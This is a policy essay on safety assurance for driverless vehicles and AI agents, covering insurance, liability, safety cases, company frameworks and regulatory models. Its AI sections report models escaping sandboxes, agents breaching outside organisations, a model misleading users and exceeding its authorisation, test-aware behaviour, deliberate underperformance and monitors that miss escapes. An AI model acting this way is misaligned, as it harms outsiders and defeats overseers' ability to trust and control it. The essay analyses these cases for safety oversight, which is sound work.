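### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer can encourage safety by charging safer companies less, or by refusing to cover unsafe ones. Suppose the law required the start-up with the dangerous fault to carry £200 million of cover. Its insurer would charge at least £4 million a year extra because of the fault, so the start-up would save money by spending £1 million to correct it. But if the insurer couldn't check whether the fault had been corrected, the premium would be the same either way, and the start-up would again leave the fault alone.

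The British Act gives insurers another way to influence behaviour. A policy can exclude cover for an insured person's own injuries if they result from that person's failure to install an update they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The insurer still has to compensate an injured pedestrian, but may recover the money from the person who failed to install the update.

Petrol stations provide good evidence that insurers' prices reduce accidents. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, 2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks after Michigan replaced a state fund with private insurance. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced them, and leaks fell by more than 20%. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, 2021) found that human drivers who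 let an insurer monitor their driving in exchange for possible discounts became about 30% safer while they were monitored.

Insurance can make people less careful, since someone else pays for their mistakes. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states over almost three decades and found that wider car insurance led to more road deaths. The effect seems to depend on whether the price of insurance responds to what the customer does.

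Insurers find it harder to judge the risk of an autonomous system than that of a fuel tank. They can look up a tank's age, but can't easily tell whether a retrained neural network is safer than the last one. Claims records help with large fleets, but a small fleet may go years without a claim even if it is unsafe. The insurer would then have to read the safety case or inspect the company, which costs money and may drive the customer to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such obstacles often keep insurers from doing much to reduce risk.

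The largest developers may carry much of their own risk, which leaves insurers little influence over them. Insurers therefore seem most useful for small and medium-sized companies that couldn't pay for a serious accident themselves. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether insurers have made driverless fleets safer.

### Whether meeting a federal standard should bar a lawsuit

Under American law, a state's vehicle standard must be identical to any federal standard that covers the same matter, as PolicyRisk's *§30103 Relationship to Other Laws* explains. But under the same statute, complying with a federal standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims.

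The Supreme Court has recognised an exception for claims that would defeat an important aim of a federal safety rule. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it blocked a claim over a car without an airbag because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a claim over a seat with only a lap belt because, although regulators had permitted that option too, keeping the choice open was not an important aim of the rule.

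The U.S. *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, introduced in the House on 6 August, would go much further. Its stated purpose is to prohibit common-law liability for failing to exceed the applicable federal standards in how a vehicle is built or equipped.

Supporters argue that NHTSA considers engineering data, costs and public comments, while a jury sees one terrible accident with the benefit of hindsight. The American Trucking Associations says in *ATA Backs Bill to Preserve Universal Vehicle Safety Regs* (2026) that companies should be able to rely on the agency's decision. The Trucker adds its complaint that state juries are in effect setting their own standards, sometimes years after a manufacturer built the vehicle. Carmakers and two national insurance associations also endorse the bill. Insurers may want safer vehicles, but they also benefit when courts award less.

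The plaintiffs' lawyers in the Tesla appeal argued that a company that can't be sued for doing the minimum has less reason to do more, and their argument applies here too. Federal law describes the standards as minimums, and they become outdated. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that commenters told NHTSA that numerous provisions may no longer suit current vehicles. If a manufacturer learns of a danger after NHTSA writes a rule, a lawsuit may be the only pressure on it to act before the agency updates the rule.

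The case for barring liability claims against a manufacturer that complied with regulation is strongest where regulators considered the specific danger and deliberately chose how to handle it, as in *Geier*. The EU Product Liability Directive is narrower and exempts a manufacturer only if complying with the law caused the defect. A company would be protected if a lamp the law required dazzled cyclists, but passing every required test would not be enough on its own.

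The bill's effect on driverless vehicles depends largely on the word "applicable". No federal standard yet covers how these vehicles drive, so a claim over bad driving might still be possible under the bill. That could change once NHTSA adopts its planned driving-competency tests. If a driverless taxi that had passed a test with neatly placed cones then hit a road worker among fallen cones, the company could argue that the worker had no claim.

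## Assurance for AI agents that act through software

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, open websites and send messages. The same agent may repair a program and book a flight, so nobody can approve it for a single job. In 2026, several companies' agents accessed outside computer systems without permission, in some cases while their developers were testing or training them. The companies responded with pauses, new monitoring and their first safety cases, and nearly all of these measures were voluntary.

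### Which assurance tools become weaker

The safety case for a driverless taxi covers a stated operational design domain. An agent with a web browser has no such boundary, because it can open almost any page and act on what it finds there. This weakens hazard analysis, since engineers can't work through the operating scenarios of a system that people use for almost everything. A developer can set a partial boundary, for instance by limiting the agent to one folder and blocking its internet access. Software can enforce such limits more exactly than a taxi can recognise conditions outside its domain, such as fog. But each limit makes the agent less useful and works only if the agent can't get round it.

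Developers also find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and its abilities emerge from the data and the scale of training. Verification is therefore even weaker than it is for a taxi's pedestrian detector, which at least has a single stated task.

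Change control is also harder, because a company that builds an agent on another firm's model may not control which version the agent uses. Suppose a hospital tests an appointment-booking agent in March, and the supplier replaces the underlying model in April. The hospital's safety case would still describe the agent as it was before the change.

Statistical evidence of safety is weaker when people deliberately misuse a system. The calculations for driverless cars treat crashes as chance events, but an attacker searches for a system's weakest point. If a safeguard blocks 9,990 of 10,000 differently worded harmful requests, its failure rate is only 0.1%, but an attacker who finds one of the other ten may be able to reuse and share it. The time a skilled attacker takes to find such a request is a more useful measure, so developers have people attack their models before release, which is called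 red-teaming.

Any test result is less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this 2025 Anthropic model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, it behaved badly more often in some cases, but it was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. Anthropic could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates. Volkswagen's diesel cars also performed better during emissions tests, but engineers had programmed them to do so.

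Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Some look for "scheming", in which a model secretly does things its developer doesn't want. A 2025 report by Britain's AI Security Institute, discussed in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. In one well-known experiment, a model threatened blackmail after researchers had deliberately closed off its other options. The experiment shows that the model can make such a threat under those conditions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

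### How a safety case for a model works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Lee and colleagues build such explanations from claims, arguments and evidence, as in other safety cases, but add kinds of argument that suit models without a specification. One is to compare the model with whatever people use now.

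Their case study is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Nobody has formally certified the officials who do this work, so a developer might argue only that the system is no worse than they are. Suppose officials disagree with an expert panel on 12% of bids and the system disagrees on 9%. The system does better on average, but if it always underrates small firms, those firms would repeatedly lose contracts, whereas different officials' mistakes might partly cancel out.

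Another kind is an inability argument, which claims that a model can't do enough harm to matter. Lee and colleagues cite a template by Goemans and colleagues for making this argument about cyberattacks. The table applies this kind of argument to a fictional model.

| Step | Content of the safety case | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Releasing the model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks | The developer set the limit too high |
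| Risk model | The likeliest danger is that the model helps a beginner break into a small company's network | A more dangerous use that nobody considered |
| Proxy tasks | A model that could do this could also complete a set of practice tasks | A real attack that needs different skills |
| Elicitation | Testers gave the model good tools and instructions, so it performed as well as it could | Better tools that appear after release, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
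| Result | The model failed all 300 attempts at the tasks | Too few attempts |

The elicitation step is easy to neglect because careless testing gives the developer a reassuring result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists a commitment to avoid underestimating a model's abilities among the elements that company policies share.

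The number of attempts matters too. After 300 failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than about 1% of the time. But a beginner can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 5,800 attempts with no successes.

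An inability argument fails once a model becomes capable enough. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. The developers had to argue instead that safeguards would contain the model even if it was dangerous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolated computing environments (sandboxes) and monitoring for unsafe actions.

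Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in one run in 1,000, and the monitor misses 5% of escapes. An escape would then go unnoticed in one run in 20,000. But a model capable enough to find a gap in the sandbox may also be better at looking harmless. If the monitor misses half of such a model's escapes, one run in 2,000 would include an unnoticed escape. The developer therefore needs evidence of how the monitor performs during escapes, as well as its average score.

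*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) rethinks the foundations of safety cases for these models. The work was done at the University of York, where SACE also originated. This connection is useful because AI developers have little experience with safety cases and can learn from failed ones such as the Nimrod's.

### What OpenAI wants before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for a requirement that developers produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards that shape its behaviour. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI does not demand them now. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous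 as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

It makes sense to require the documents before training. A half-finished taxi can stay in a workshop, but an agent in training already runs commands on real computers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main guidelines:

- Avoid rewarding models that cheat, and check training data for tasks that invite cheating.
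- Have capable models attack the sandboxes first, so that engineers can close the gaps.
- Store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them.
- Track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which work must stop.

The guidelines would also prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less informative for monitoring. The guidelines do not cover the use of models after training, inside or outside the company.

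According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. Safety work would also count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for a run. This would give them a reason to take the documents seriously, although everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI.

By November, the company had built part of this into its software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A system called Control Room checks whether each job has permission to continue, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it rejects all requests.

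Reaching that decision may take much longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern and to have staff establish within another 30 minutes whether it is a false alarm. An agent that takes one action a second could take 3,600 in that hour. Automatic stopping would help, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor can trigger a stop itself.

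Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety, said that fully implementing the September guidelines would be a great improvement but might not be enough (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). That seems right, since Control Room can check that someone has approved a safety case but not whether the case is any good.

### Company frameworks and European law

The largest developers publish frameworks that state which abilities would be dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal safety group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

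*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) shows that companies had written commitments resembling safety cases before the 2026 incidents. Anthropic, for example, planned to develop an "affirmative case" identifying the risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. But companies wrote these commitments themselves and can change them.

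Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. It requires them to report why a model's risks are acceptable before they put the model on the market. In many cases it also requires an independent outside evaluation. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as carmakers would under the SELF DRIVE Act, but the Commission can question the result.

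OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match the code and California's law on frontier AI. It applies the framework's risk process to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might circumvent oversight. This may leave gaps before release, when OpenAI's September incident happened.

### Guidance for organisations that use agents

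Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance, keep people accountable for what it does, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. For example, a bank could let an agent draft payments but not send them. The bank would then have something close to an operational design domain for the agent, even if the model's developer had not defined one.

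The American standards agency NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage standards for agents' security and identity. Identity matters because website operators need to know which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. Identity standards could also help investigators trace an incident, but the initiative does not itself provide companies with instructions for making an agent safe.

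### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and board oversight. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

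The accord is not legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or test method. Its wording is a more basic limitation. In the text given in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A monitor that misses half of all escapes might still operate as its designers intended. The auditor would also need to judge whether the controls are good enough, and the accord sets no acceptance criterion for that.

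*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord's signatories say that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law later. A separate presidential order in June created a voluntary arrangement under which the government examines frontier models before release. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting on unpublished rules for these models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company follows the rules.

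### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

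Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval before they publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on those terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR had proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on its access.

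Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is too favorable to the company, because bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank did not choose and can't dismiss, while Anthropic chose METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. They have to read a large volume of internal documents and design their own tests, so they could leave much unreviewed.

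Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These are good conditions, but they don't include the power to delay a release. A published warning can embarrass a company into waiting. This may work for Anthropic because it has built its reputation on safety, but it would work less well for a developer that cared less about criticism.

### What the incidents revealed

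The table shows three cases at OpenAI in 2026.

| Case | Who or what caught it first | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| In July, a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks and expanded monitoring |
| In September, a model in training gained limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot | OpenAI's monitor | Stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, then resumed without live internet access |
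| In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misled users about its actions and went beyond what they had authorised | OpenAI's own testing | Cancelled the release |

Voluntary measures did not detect the July attack while it was happening. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The company now says the attack showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

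The Preparedness Framework helps explain the gap. OpenAI did not decide until August that Astra might be Critical, and before then the framework's main requirement concerned deployment. However, an agent can harm outsiders during testing, even if no one has released it.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar failures, in which models reached real organisations during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April.

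OpenAI did better in September, when its monitor caught the escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports how long the pause that followed lasted. But a table of known incidents leaves out any escapes that monitors missed. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* says OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, so these cases are only part of the problem.

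Help Net Security reports that the expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Large developers can afford this more easily than small ones, and a developer under pressure may be tempted to monitor less. This is a reason to make some monitoring compulsory, since careful companies would otherwise pay more than their rivals.

### Broken pledges and real pauses

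In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a change Transformer reported under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors.

OpenAI paused some training in August and stopped its most capable models again in September. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any security incident.

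Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He nevertheless wants the industry to slow down, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. OpenAI likewise says its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

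Critics doubt that this is enough. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, says that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that the rush between launches leaves too little time for care. He wants them to have redundant protections like those at nuclear plants and busy airports, and thinks that new rules alone won't change the culture. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

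The pauses are good evidence that companies will accept some commercial loss after a serious incident, but much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year while a rival overtook it. Mowshowitz suggested in September that Anthropic could hold back new models because it already had a strong one, and its revised policy still allowed for a pause in that situation. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks each, and the company itself decided when it was safe to resume.

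Removing the February commitment therefore still matters, because without a stated trigger outsiders cannot ask whether the company has reached it and whether it stopped. They can see only the pauses the company chose to make, not the ones it considered and rejected.

### Proposals to make the limits binding

Both companies have proposed common rules since October. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the pace of frontier development, and speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over their own improvement. InfoCom reports that OpenAI published its proposal a few hours later. The proposal would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a threshold.

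OpenAI wants to base these thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p* to each piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity over *N* pieces is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower score. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but it works poorly as a legal limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. An agent could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations as well, which would help if outsiders could repeat them. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published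 perplexity scores, because these come from its internal code.

The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that in June OpenAI had supported mandatory evaluations by a government centre that could recommend safeguards but not block a release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could at least agree on common measurements. Unless someone outside the companies can check those measurements and stop a training run that exceeds the limits, the companies could abandon them as easily as Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause.

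## How regulation and voluntary measures are combined

No government relies on a single measure to make autonomous systems safe. A driverless taxi in San Francisco must meet federal vehicle standards, hold state permits and carry insurance. Its developer also follows voluntary standards, and people injured by the taxi can sue the developer. Some of these measures reinforce one another, while others duplicate work or interfere with each other. There are three theories about which combinations will work, all older than driverless taxis.

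### Three theories about mixing measures

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should begin by persuading a company and become stricter only if the company doesn't cooperate. They draw the regulator's options as a pyramid. Officials settle most cases at the base, with advice and persuasion. The higher levels are, in order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and permanent revocation of it. A company has good reason to take the advice if it knows the regulator could close it down.

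An enforcement pyramid, which starts with gentle measures and escalates to severe penalties, needs a regulator that deals with the same company repeatedly, can see whether the company has complied, and is willing to use the severe penalties. Treating a first breach gently can also make breaking the rules profitable. If skipping a safety check saves a company £1 million a year, and the regulator has a one in four chance of noticing each year, the company can expect to save about £4 million before its first warning. That may be tolerable for late paperwork, but a regulator should start further up the pyramid when a fault could kill people.

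In *Smart Regulation* (1998), Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky argue that people outside government, such as insurers, customers, industry bodies and campaign groups, can also put pressure on a company. They sometimes see more than officials do. In Austin, for example, the school district's bus cameras recorded Waymo's violations. Gunningham and Grabosky recommend the least intrusive mix of measures that will work, with stronger ones in reserve.

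They also warn that measures can undermine each other. A rule requiring lidar in every autonomous taxi would take away much of the freedom that a performance-based rule gives developers. Lawsuits can also make developers less frank in their incident reports. Published crash rates, by contrast, help insurers, customers and regulators. Outsiders are most useful when they have good information and a reason to act on it.

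Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) is about choosing the right kind of legal rule. If companies are similar enough for one method to suit them all, a regulator can prescribe that method. If the regulator can measure the harm it wants to prevent, a performance-based rule is usually better. Where companies differ and the harm is hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer suggest a management-based rule, provided the companies can analyse their own risks and inspectors can tell a serious plan from a copied one.

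Management-based rules suit new driverless taxis, because their designs differ and a small fleet doesn't drive far enough for regulators to measure its death rate. But Waymo's fleet has driven 271 million miles, which is enough to measure its injury crash rate fairly precisely, so a regulator could now hold the company to a limit on that rate. The regulator would still have to judge a competitor with 20 cars mainly by its plans and procedures.

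### Results from other industries

Enforcement seems to work best when companies believe they will be penalized for violations. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. An additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, almost entirely because other mills saw that the regulator was serious. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. This supports having a credible threat at the top of the enforcement pyramid but gives little support for using warnings alone.

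Inspections can help too. California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones the agency could have chosen but didn't. The inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

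The best-known test of management-based regulation concerns toxic chemicals. By the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how to reduce pollution, but generally didn't require them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, used records from about 31,000 factories across the country and found that those required to plan cut their toxic releases more, by roughly 30%. The benefit faded after about six years, perhaps because factories made the easiest changes first. Regulators that rely on safety plans should therefore expect to tighten their requirements.

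Voluntary programmes have a mixed record, even within one industry. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own safety and environmental programme, from 1988 to 2001. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69%. But in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they found that members' plants released 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

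A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If the same reasoning applies to driverless taxis, voluntary measures should do more to prevent crashes, which damage the company's cars and reputation, than to stop taxis from blocking ambulances, which does the company very little harm.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Companies were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Sites with poor records were less likely to keep it. Voluntary measures therefore seem to work best alongside regulation, and they seem least effective for the companies that most need to improve.

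None of these studies covers autonomous systems, and only the California inspections were random, so the effects may differ in size for such systems, though monitoring probably still matters.

### Australia's choice among packages

In 2017, Australia's National Transport Commission, which advises the country's transport ministers, compared four complete safety packages for automated vehicles: keeping the current approach, letting companies certify their own systems, approving systems before sale, and accrediting the companies. Its *Assuring the safety of automated vehicles* (2017) records that ministers approved mandatory self-certification for use until international standards existed.

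Self-certification under this scheme involves the government more than it does in the United States. Each company must explain in a Statement of Compliance how it will manage a list of risks, and officials must be satisfied that its processes are adequate. The scheme is closer to a management-based rule with an initial check.

Ministers wanted to know the costs and benefits first. The National Transport Commission's *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (2018) compared four options.

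| Option | Before the system goes on sale | Once it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Existing vehicle rules, with no safety check specific to automated driving | Existing powers, such as recalls |
| 2. Existing frameworks | The company certifies its system against 11 criteria under existing vehicle law | Existing powers, plus controls linked to the certification |
| 3. New system | The same criteria, with a dedicated national agency | New offences and enforcement tools |
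| 4. New system with a safety duty | As in option 3 | As in option 3, plus a general duty to keep the system safe "so far as reasonably practicable" |

Five of the 11 criteria concern driving: the operational design domain, traffic law, competence on the road, the minimal risk condition and encounters with emergency services. Four concern the company's work: its design and validation processes, system upgrades, cybersecurity and checks for Australian roads. The last two cover the controls and displays people use, and education and training. Companies would also have to record and share data, have a corporate presence in Australia and meet minimum financial requirements.

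The Commission had too little information to estimate costs and benefits in money, so it judged each option's effects on road safety, the uptake of automated vehicles, costs to industry, costs to governments, and flexibility. Options 2, 3 and 4 did better than the baseline. Option 4 did best, mainly because it was the only one to meet every road safety criterion. A company can satisfy all 11 criteria on the day of sale and still meet an unforeseen danger, which the general duty would require it to deal with. Option 3 offered more certainty about costs.

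Most consultation respondents who stated a preference also supported option 4. Carmakers preferred the existing framework, which would give them a single regulator and an easy route to international standards. The Commission recommended option 2 for first supply and more work on safety in use. Ministers endorsed the approach to first supply on 15 November 2018.

This was a sensible compromise on the point of sale, since UN rules were likely to replace any Australian criteria. But it postponed the safety duty, which had put option 4 ahead. Transurban, a toll-road company, had suggested adding the duty to option 2 straight away and adapting the rest later. The Commission saw merit in this, and it would probably have been the better choice, because the duty didn't depend on the technical standards that were still to come.

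Australian governments aimed to finish the whole framework by 2020, but they missed that target and a later one that Collie reported in *Australian self driving vehicle regulations due by 2026*. Ministers agreed in 2022 that a national Automated Vehicle Safety Law would govern vehicles in use, and the National Transport Commission is still helping to turn the agreed policies into legislation. The Australian government's page *Automated vehicles* says a new vehicle standard will adopt the UN regulation of June 2026. Trials still need case-by-case permission, according to the Australian law firm Astris Law.

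An interviewee in Changing Lanes' *Driving Automation in Australia* points out that Australia's existing rules clearly require a driver, so the delay has not filled the streets with unreviewed driverless taxis. The result is close to a ban with exemptions, which was not among the Commission's four options.

### Europe, Britain and the United States

The European package focuses on approval. An authority reviews the taxi's safety case before sale, and can later restrict or withdraw the approval. The European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules. Manufacturers also face compensation claims from injured people under the new Product Liability Directive. Harmonised standards supply some of the technical detail. UN Regulation No. 185 should enter into force around the end of January 2027.

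Britain also approves vehicles, but it relies more on continuing duties. While a vehicle is authorised, a named company is responsible for how it drives. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, officials can order a company to correct a problem or make amends, fine it, or suspend its authorisation. These powers are much like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Withholding safety information can be a crime. The government still has to finish the Statement of Safety Principles and the rules for supervising vehicles in use.

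The United States relies on self-certification, recalls, lawsuits and state permits. On 3 September 2026, the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for autonomous vehicles to 2030. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, lists four objectives: to prioritise safety, provide regulatory certainty, promote American innovation and help vehicles operate across state lines.

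The law firm Holland & Knight explains in Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy is guidance and creates no new obligations. It is mainly useful for showing which measures the department wants to add. Besides NHTSA's planned competency standards and new guidance, these include faster exemptions for vehicles without manual controls and rules for driverless lorries. The department also wants other countries to recognise American self-certification, but governments that have just agreed to approve vehicles themselves will be hard to persuade.

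The strategy leaves vehicle safety with the federal government, and licensing, registration and traffic law with the states. Yet six weeks earlier, in a letter published in Mondaq, Transportation Secretary Duffy had asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme "with preemptive authority", which could override state laws. If Congress agreed, companies that joined could avoid some of the state rules that now make up for the lack of federal review.

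### A fleet that enters closed roads

A single fault shows how differently these packages work. Suppose the software in the hypothetical fleet of 2,000 taxis treats traffic cones as ordinary obstacles and steers between them. The fleet enters about four closed roads a week, and one entry in 50 injures someone, usually a road worker. If uncorrected, the fault would cause an injury about every three months.

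A European examiner could catch the taxi's failure to detect closed roads before sale by asking how the taxi identifies a closure and setting out cones on a test track. The developer would pay for the correction and the delay, and nobody would get hurt. If the examiner missed the fault, the next safeguard would be the UN rules, which require reports when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain. But a taxi that doesn't detect a closed road also won't detect that it has left its domain, so its recorder may not log the event. The developer would probably hear from a passenger or a road crew first. If that took a week and the developer then waited 30 days to tell the authority, the taxis would have entered about 20 closed roads.

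British officials would have the same chance to catch the fault before authorising the taxi. After launch, they could learn of it without a crash or a report from the developer, because driving onto a closed road is a traffic infraction and the police could tell the regulator directly. If the regulator restricted the fleet three weeks after the first entry, the taxis would have entered about 12 closed roads. The developer would pay for the correction and any fine, and taxpayers would pay for the official investigation, at least initially.

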